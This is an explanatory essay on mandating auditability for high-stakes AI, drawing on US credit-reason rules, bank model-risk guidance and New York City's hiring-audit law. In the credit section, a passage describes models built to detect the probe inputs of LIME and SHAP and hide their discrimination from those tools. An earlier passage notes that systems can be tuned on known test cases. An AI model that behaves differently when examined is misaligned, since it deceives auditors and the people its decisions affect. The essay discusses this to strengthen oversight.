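# Whether high-stakes AI should be required to be auditable by design

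## What an auditability requirement asks for

An AI system is auditable by design when its developer has built it from the start so that an outside party can check how it was made and how it behaves. Some laws make this a condition for using AI in high-stakes decisions, and many more proposals would. A decision is high-stakes when an error can deprive people of their liberty, health, income or safety, or can harm many people at once. Banks, employers, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces already use AI for such decisions. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face similar demands because one model can be used across many sectors.

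Legislators take the idea of auditability from older industries, where financial auditors and food-safety testers examine material that a company keeps private and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. AI adds a difficulty because many of the best-performing systems compute their answers through internal numbers that no person chose and that nobody, including the developers, can fully read. Regulators therefore have to decide how much auditability to require. It may be enough that outsiders can test a system thoroughly. Requiring that someone also be able to follow how the system reaches each answer may exclude systems that work well.

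### Audits, auditors and auditability

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines what an organisation does, records and claims, then gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition and separates two activities within it. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the company behind it. A company that claims very little gives auditors almost nothing to verify, so the paper says auditors should also apply outside standards.

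In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor uses the system checks it against a stated standard and reaches a finding. People disagree about how independent the auditor must be. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, describes third-party auditors as having no contract with the company. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer pay auditors who disclose their financial ties, but they also want other ways of paying explored urgently. Companies also audit themselves. Their staff see far more than an outsider would, but Raji objects that they usually do these audits before release and rarely publish them.

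Auditability is what makes an audit possible. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) locate it partly in the system and partly in the organisation around it, which together provide documents, traceable data, logs and access for the auditor. They say a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can understand its workings. Developers of complex models often try to make them explainable with post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. An interpretable model needs no such account, because it is simple enough for a person to follow exactly how each input changes the output.

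The terms "transparency" and "interpretability" have no settled meaning. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, the US standards agency NIST (2021) used "transparency" for whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and "interpretability" for whether that output helps someone make a meaningful decision. A statute that uses either word without defining it leaves unclear which meaning a company has to satisfy.

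### Learned representations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The numbers that the finished network computes between input and output are its learned representation, which training shaped without a programmer writing it down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

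For example, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors cannot tell a man from a woman better than chance from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs, and it distinguished the sexes with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that if you pick one man's photograph and one woman's at random, the network's scores will rank the pair correctly 97 times in 100. Heat maps suggest that the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, matters to the result, but they do not show which of its features matter, and statistical analysis has not identified them either.

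Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, approach the same task from the other side. They take 42 measurements that do have names, among them the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour of the tissue around it. A logistic regression combines them:

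P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₂x₄₂

Each x is a measurement and each β is the weight that the fitting procedure gives it. Yamashita and colleagues learned from models of this kind that women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and greener tissue around the disc. The model identifies sex correctly for 80.4% of people over 40. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the two models used data from different populations, so the difference between the two figures means little. Yamashita and colleagues still take the shortfall as a sign that their measurements may miss part of the difference between the sexes. Any other features the network uses have not yet been identified.

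Some of what a model represents may never get a human description. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that people or programs can identify across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural human description. A single artificial neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to people, so reading a network neuron by neuron does not work well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers should coin new words for what models represent.

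### Records, access and understanding

The word "auditable" covers demands for records, for access and for understanding, and a law can impose any of these without the others.

Records are documentation, logs and the provenance of data. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", which consists largely of documentation throughout a system's life and traceable decisions. Records are especially important for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers keep tamper-protected logs of an agent's inputs, calls to other software, outputs and rejected plans. *Auditable Agents* (2026) says such logs should let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied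 with policy and attribute responsibility.

Access means an outsider is allowed to test the system or inspect its internals. Understanding means a person can follow how the system gets from input to output.

Suppose the developer of the retina network had kept the source of every photograph, the training code, each version of the weights and a log of every prediction, and gave an auditor the weights so that she could run any photograph she liked. She could measure how often the network erred for older patients or with a new make of camera, alter a photograph gradually to see how the score changed, and print out every number in the calculation. The system would meet requirements for records and access, but neither she nor the developer could say what about one patient's eye produced the answer "woman". Tools for studying a network's internals would help only in part because, as Barez and colleagues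 warn, a mechanism that researchers identify may be one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. If the network relied on some quirk of the clinics that supplied the photographs, she would probably discover this only if she thought to test for it.

The 42-measurement regression, with the same paperwork and the same access, would satisfy all the demands.

### Etzioni and Li's proposal

An early proposal, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, a short article by Etzioni and Li in *Wired* in July 2019, advocated "auditable AI" over explainable AI. Outsiders would query a system automatically and at scale, using real or invented cases. They could test whether a risk score changes with the defendant's gender, or whether a loan decision changes if the applicant lives in a historically minority neighbourhood. Regulators would require an interface for such queries instead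 of explanations that do not match the model.

Etzioni and Li argued that a neutral third party is a better check on bias than an explanation controlled by the algorithm's creator, and that companies would resist audits less because they could keep their data and code private. They also doubted that explanations of complex models could be both simple and true, since thousands of inputs may each contribute slightly to the result. Even a simple model can mislead its readers. In one medical data set, a history of asthma was associated with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia because patients with asthma received immediate care.

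Etzioni and Li's proposal took up the idea of "AI guardians", outside systems that would watch over other AI systems. Oren Etzioni had suggested these with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, as UW CSE's *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016) reported. Around the same time as the proposal, Cynthia Rudin argued instead for interpretable models, a case covered in Kingery's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* (2019). Etzioni and Li did not claim to have removed all need for explanation, and granted that a patient with a cancer diagnosis will still want one.

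### The ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, an auditor can submit cases and read the system's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the higher levels and the techniques each allows.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs | Test sets; attacks that try inputs and observe the results |
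| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the internals, without copying the weights | Attacks that use gradients; study of internal mechanisms; further training |
| White-box | The weights and all internal computations | All of the above, and copying the model |
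| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and method; better-aimed tests |

Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, so an attacker can use them to choose which changes to make. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out harmful abilities that a model has but does not display. Outside-the-box access is more a separate category than another level of access, and it overlaps with the demand for records.

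Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. An auditor cannot test every possible input, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks for the developer and show how the system would actually behave, and the paper treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit. The two positions are compatible, but they differ over when an auditor should be able to insist on more access. Researchers have since measured the effects of access directly.

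Labels such as "grey-box" don't reliably show what access an auditor received. For Casper and colleagues, grey-box access includes a limited view of a model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, instructions and other material around a deployed model, but not its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that access also depends on the information and time evaluators are given. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the developer Anthropic. Evaluators of language models sometimes also see the chain of thought, the text that a model writes to itself while working towards an answer.

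Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with more access could work out a model's size from its output probabilities or misuse a version without safeguards, and that supervising visitors takes up the developer's staff time. They think developers can probably contain these risks with interfaces that keep the weights out of reach, confidentiality agreements and other precautions from older industries.

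### Before and after release

A check before release can prevent harm. European product law relies on one, the conformity assessment, which shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. Evaluators who must wait for release can test only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave too few results for a statistically sound conclusion.

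A check before release goes out of date because developers update their models, people find new uses for them, and some systems keep learning from their users. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, began producing racist posts within 24 hours. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

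Investigators who arrive after an accident often have the least access to the system. *AI Forensics* gives the external regulator as its standard example of black-box access, since anything deeper requires the cooperation of the company that holds the model. For investigations to be useful, the law has to secure the logs and a stored copy of the model before anything goes wrong, which is much of what "by design" adds to "auditable".

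### The case for a mandate and the case against

The basic argument for a mandate is that a developer knows more about a system's faults than anyone the system harms, and often gains by staying silent. For example, the maker of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, keeps the formula secret, so defendants cannot fully challenge the basis of a score. Verma and colleagues recount how journalists at ProPublica had to work from outcomes instead, and reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The maker disputed the charge of bias.

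Voluntary audits leave much of the problem unsolved, because a careless developer can make claims similar to a careful one's while spending less on safety work. Brundage and colleagues fear that the market will favour careless developers. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, supports requiring independent evaluations "where warranted". In *AI Auditing* (2025), Farley and Lansang call for government-mandated audits by professional auditors, modelled on financial auditing.

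Opponents object to the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which burdens small firms most, though another group told NTIA that audits cost little compared with overall development. Immature standards are a harder problem. Raji herself concedes that algorithmic auditing has no professional code and no agreed definition of a thorough audit, and an industry respondent argued to NTIA that employers should face no audit requirement until there are accepted ways of measuring bias. An audit against a weak standard can also give false assurance. The public tends to think that a passed audit guarantees more than the auditor examined, and companies learn to improve the measured number while neglecting what it was meant to measure. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, discuss both dangers.

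The remaining objection is that a mandate would keep useful systems out of use. In its guidance on managing AI risk, NIST accepts that organisations may have to trade off predictive accuracy against interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe an example of this trade-off in concept bottleneck models, which make a network compute its answer from a list of concepts people defined in advance. These models lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant, as a list of named retinal measurements presumably does.

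An auditability mandate may require records, access for testers, or an understanding of how the system works. A developer can provide the first two for any network, however opaque, so the loss of accuracy is a concern mainly when the law requires understanding. The argument that developers stay silent about their systems justifies making a company hand over what it knows, but the company may not understand a learned representation either. Requiring understanding therefore needs a further reason, for example, that tests cannot cover every situation a system will meet, or that a bank owes a rejected applicant a reason she can contest.

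## Consumer credit: lenders that must give reasons

Congress amended US lending law in 1976 to require lenders to tell people why they were refused credit. To comply, lenders must understand something about each decision as well as keep records, and they have had decades to find out which models allow this. Bank supervisors separately expect banks to check their models before relying on them. Both the law and the supervisors' expectation have changed recently.

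### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. A lender that refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit must also give the customer specific reasons in writing, or explain how to get them. The lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application.

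The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The lender must name its principal reasons, and may not just say that the applicant missed its qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

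A lender has to understand its decision only well enough to know which factors counted against the applicant. It need not say how or why they did. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining it. The lender must also disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to models that lenders themselves cannot interpret. A lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. According to the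 circular, the duty to give reasons is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their finances or correct a mistake.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on its sample refusal forms and 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the bureau would now issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. He raised no specific objection to either circular and said the bureau might reissue some guidance.

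The withdrawal did not change the law that the circulars interpreted. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate reasons and make no exception for complex models, so a court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion without relying on the circular. But lenders now face a less active enforcer and no longer have the explicit warning about approximations.

Other parts of Regulation B are in dispute. Two civil-society groups sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 for removing or narrowing three of the regulation's protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not the notice of reasons.

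Colorado is adding to the federal duty. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors.

### What supervisors expect of a model

SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011, was the main American text on checking bank models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The covering letter for the new text, known as SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

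Validation remains central. A bank's reviewers examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and check whether it performs worse as products and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. These experts may be the bank's own employees, so validation does not require a third-party audit.

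The agencies do not require anyone to understand a model completely. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that evaluating the theory behind a model may be impractical, and mentions interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives. A bank may never receive the code or data for a model it buys, but it is still expected to learn about the model's design and test its performance.

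The guidance is not compulsory. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary credit-scoring models, including machine learning models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and said that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI.

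On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that banks may classify their uses of AI by the possible consequences and the degree of human oversight instead of by technical sophistication. Under that approach, a model would not count as riskier merely for being opaque. The framework isn't binding either, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

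A 2026 OCC report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), still lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI in banks. But in consumer lending, the only binding federal requirement that lenders understand their models comes from the duty to give reasons.

### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each of several facts about an applicant and adds up the points. In an invented example, Dana applies to a lender whose scorecard has a pass mark of 200.

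| Factor | Dana's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 38 | 13 |
| Late payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 62 | 17 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 33 | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 34 | none | 34 | none |
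| Total | 160 | 202 | | 220 | |

Dana is 40 points short of the pass mark. To choose the reasons, the lender looks for the factors on which she scored furthest below other applicants. The CFPB lets the lender compare her either with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares Dana with people who just passed, the reasons are high card balances and a short credit history. If it compares Dana with all applicants, they are high card balances and late payments. The lender may use either method, so the "principal reasons" can vary even when anyone can follow the model. But with a scorecard, Dana or a regulator who has the table can check the lender's arithmetic and see exactly how the choice of comparison changed the reasons.

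### Reasons from a complex model

Suppose the lender switches to boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The lender can no longer read off points, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so it uses a post-hoc explanation method.

Suppose the model predicts the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone at 10% or above. Dana has high card balances, a short credit history and a late payment. The explanation method compares her with a reference applicant who has none of these, and gets the model's prediction for every combination of their traits. The numbers in this example are also invented.

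| Facts taken from Dana | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Short history | 4% |
| High balances | 5% |
| Late payment | 9% |
| Short history and late payment | 9% |
| High balances and late payment | 10% |
| High balances and short history | 12% |
| All three | 17% |

SHAP, a popular method based on an idea from game theory, adds Dana's facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the increase each one causes. The late payment always adds 5 percentage points. High balances add 1 point if they come before the short history and 8 if they come after it. Each happens in half the orders, so the average is 4.5. The short history likewise adds either 0 or 7 points, an average of 3.5. The three contributions sum to 13 points, the whole difference between 4% and 17%. SHAP therefore ranks the late payment first, high balances second and the short history last.

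Another method starts with Dana as she is and removes one fact at a time. Her predicted risk falls by 8 points, from 17% to 9%, without the high balances, by 7 without the short history, and by 5 without the late payment. The late payment ranked first under SHAP but ranks last here, so a lender that gives two reasons would replace it with the short history.

Both results are correct. SHAP divides up the total difference between Dana and the reference applicant, while the removal method measures the effect of a single change. The removal method is probably more useful to Dana, because paying down her cards would bring her to 9% and get her the loan, whereas without the late payment she would still be at 12%.

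A real model with 500 inputs has far too many mixtures to try, so explanation software tries only a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Some mixtures also match no real person, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's predictions for them mean little. Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often differ on which inputs matter most, and that practitioners lack a principled way to choose between them.

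A dishonest developer can build a model that makes explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading reasons. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated in real cases but not when they detected the artificial cases that these methods generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. This is a serious problem for a legal duty to give accurate reasons, because the lender chooses both the model and the method that explains it.

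### What lenders restrict, and what it costs

Some companies restrict their models so that the reasons given to applicants make sense. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, has patented a way of training neural networks so that each input can push the score in only one direction. An extra late payment, for example, can never improve anyone's score. This makes it easier to calculate how much each factor lowered an applicant's score.

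The restriction makes a model less accurate wherever the real pattern changes direction. For example, someone who uses none of her credit limit may be a slightly worse risk than someone who uses a little, and a model with this restriction cannot represent that. There is little public evidence of what else lenders have given up, because they rarely publish the models they reject.

Simpler models can predict default almost as well as complex ones. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared methods of predicting default on American mortgages. Replacing a logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, raised the AUC from about 0.85 to about 0.86. Even a gain of that size may be worthwhile for a lender with millions of loans.

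### Simple models or targeted audits

A regulator cares about more than accuracy, because a lender may use a more flexible model in ways the regulator dislikes. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse this as a delegation problem in *Unpacking the Black Box*. The lender has the data and the technology, and builds the model that serves its own goals. The regulator sets the rules but has somewhat different goals, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or fewer losses in a recession. The regulator cannot take in the whole model and sees only a simple description of it, which Blattner and colleagues represent as a linear summary using a few variables.

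The regulator can ban every model too complex for her to understand completely. This removes the conflict over how the lender uses that complexity, but it also loses useful predictions. Or she can allow complex models if a simple description of each one looks acceptable. The lender then keeps the accuracy, but may also keep any objectionable behaviour that the description misses.

Blattner and colleagues prove that banning complex models can be the best policy only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between it and the lender's model. Otherwise, the regulator does better by allowing complex models and inspecting that difference.

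A small invented example shows why. Let a credit score depend on three measurements: past repayment (a), stability of income (b) and neighbourhood (c). They are unrelated to one another, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. The regulator's ideal score is 4a + 2b. She wants neighbourhood to count for nothing because it partly stands in for race, but the lender finds it profitable and prefers 4a + 2b + 1.5c. Measure the regulator's loss by the average squared difference between the score in use and her ideal. With these measurements, this is

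loss = (weight on a − 4)² + (weight on b − 2)² + (weight on c)²

Suppose she can take in only one weight.

| Policy | Score the lender uses | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4a + 2b + 1.5c | 2.25 |
| Only models with one input | 4a | 4 |
| Audit of the most influential input | 4a + 2b + 1.5c | 2.25 |
| Audit of the disputed input | 4a + 2b | 0 |

The simple model is worse for the regulator than no regulation, because it drops income stability, an input she and the lender agreed on. Auditing the most influential input is useless, because that input is past repayment, which they also agreed on. If she audits neighbourhood instead and requires its weight to be zero, she gets her ideal score.

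The ban can still be better than an audit. Suppose the lender wants to add two objectionable measurements, each with a weight of 3. Auditing one of them leaves her with a loss of 3² = 9 from the other, while her loss under the one-input model is still only 4. Simple models are therefore attractive when the conflict is large and spread over more of the model than an audit can cover.

The case for targeting matters in practice because many explanation tools try to summarise a model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an "agnostic" explainer and show that it is generally inefficient for a regulator, who should instead choose the variables most likely to reveal the particular conflict that worries her.

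Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on credit-bureau data. They simulated a lender that trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 facts about each. They gave one simulated regulator the goal of reducing disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for a protected group, intended or not. They measured the results on borrowers left out of the training data.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates, non-minority minus minority applicants |
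|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.5 percentage points |
| Very simple model | 3.5 percentage points |
| Complex model, explainer of average behaviour | 0.9 percentage points |
| Complex model, explainer targeted at disparities | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted default considerably worse than the complex models, which remained good predictors under either audit. In a second test, the regulator wanted credit scores that would hold up in a bad economy. Audited complex models again did better than simple ones for both lender and regulator, and the targeted audit worked best.

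This is good evidence against assuming that a simple model is fair. However, the regulator in the simulation had clear goals and used them to constrain the lender. A targeted audit does little unless a regulator is willing to set the target, and American regulators have been moving away from the goal in the first test. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which brought it into line with the CFPB and other federal agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

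The audits also do not provide Dana's reasons. A regulator may learn that a model treats two groups equally on average without learning why one person was refused. If complex models were permitted under a targeted audit, the lender would still have a separate duty under Regulation B to give Dana specific reasons, and it would still have to find them with the explanation methods that disagreed about her.

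### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders rarely face this dilemma. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model.

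Rudin finds that when data are well prepared and form a table with meaningful columns, such as income or number of late payments, interpretable models are often about as accurate as neural networks or boosted trees. These interpretable models include logistic regressions and short lists of rules. One of her examples uses only age, sex and criminal record to predict rearrest, and is about as accurate as the secret COMPAS formula.

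Her group also tested the idea on credit. In 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a public competition to explain opaque models of credit risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) responded with a model that needed no separate explanation, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. The model groups related facts, gives each group its own risk score and combines the scores. Chen and colleagues report that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

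Rudin's theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models can fit a data set almost equally well. If one model classifies 10,000 loans with 78.1% accuracy and another with 78.3%, the second gets only 20 more loans right, and a fresh sample could easily reverse their order. When the set of nearly equal models is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains an interpretable one. Somebody still has to find that model, which Rudin acknowledges can take considerable computation and expertise. Rudin also acknowledges that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

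Rudin seems to disagree with Blattner and colleagues about how much accuracy a simple model loses, but they mean different kinds of simple model. Blattner and colleagues' simple lender uses a linear regression on a few variables. The model that Chen, Lin and colleagues built uses many more variables and allows nonlinear effects. It might have closed much of the accuracy gap in Blattner and colleagues' data, although nobody has shown that it would. It would also have been harder for the regulator to understand, and an additive model with 500 inputs could become too long for anyone to follow even though each part is readable.

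So a rule that limited lenders to a handful of coefficients would probably lose a lot of predictive accuracy. Requiring them to try a carefully built interpretable model before adopting an opaque one would lose much less accuracy on ordinary credit-file data, and would avoid many of the difficulties with Dana's reasons. The strongest objection to this second rule is that a regulator would need considerable skill to tell whether the lender had really tried.

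Rudin's argument about tables does not carry over easily to images and text. One pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so an image model has to construct its own features, as the retina network did. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A person can see which parts the network matched, but it measures similarity using learned representations, so it may be unclear why those parts matched.

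Large language models have no interpretable substitute of comparable ability. A lender that used a language model to judge an applicant from the text of her bank statements would still have to give her accurate reasons if it refused her. The lender would not find instructions for validating the model in the April 2026 model-risk guidance.

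## Hiring software: New York City's bias audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an independent auditor must compare how often a hiring program favours each sex and each racial group, and the employer must publish the figures before using the program. The law does not require an employer that rejects someone because of the program's score to explain the decision, whereas a lender must give a rejected applicant reasons. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

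An auditor can produce the figures from a list of applicants and the program's result for each. She doesn't have to see the model's internals or even run it, so an employer that uses a neural network can comply as easily as one that uses a scorecard. The law therefore excludes almost no technology. Its weaknesses are in what the figures measure, who has to publish them and who hires the auditor.

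### Which employers must publish, and what

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines this as software, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The law covers screening at any stage, but only for people who have applied for a specific post, so software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply is exempt. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, even if it rents the tool from a vendor.

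Whether the law covers a hiring tool often depends on the word "substantially". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, applies the word only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

A covered employer must have had its tool audited within the past year. Its website must list the audit's date, the results for each group, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. These applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500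 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

An auditor does not count as independent if it has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit it has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer or the vendor may choose and pay the auditor, so the fee evidently does not count as a disqualifying interest.

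### Working out the impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. She then divides it by the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

In this invented example, a tool chooses which of 1,000 applicants to interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
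|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 300 | 144 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 150 | 66 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black | 135 | 54 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Native American | 15 | 5 | 33% | 0.67 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and again for each combination of sex and race. If every official category is present, the audit produces 23 ratios.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, generally treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The auditor has to report the numbers but need not reach a finding.

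Some tools score each applicant, and the employer decides how high a score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers do not choose people this way. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

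### What the ratio leaves out

Impact ratios do not measure validity, meaning whether a tool picks people who will do the job well. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would have ratios close to 1. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real records, and do not specify how to make it. Among published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which the applicants' scores came from a random number function in the programming language Python. Ratios calculated from such data give no information about the tool. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites criticism that HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, dwelt on fairness while drawing attention away from questions such as whether its product works.

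The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can also miss discrimination by age or disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. The ratios required by Local Law 144 would not have revealed this age discrimination if the system had rejected men and women of every race at the same rate.

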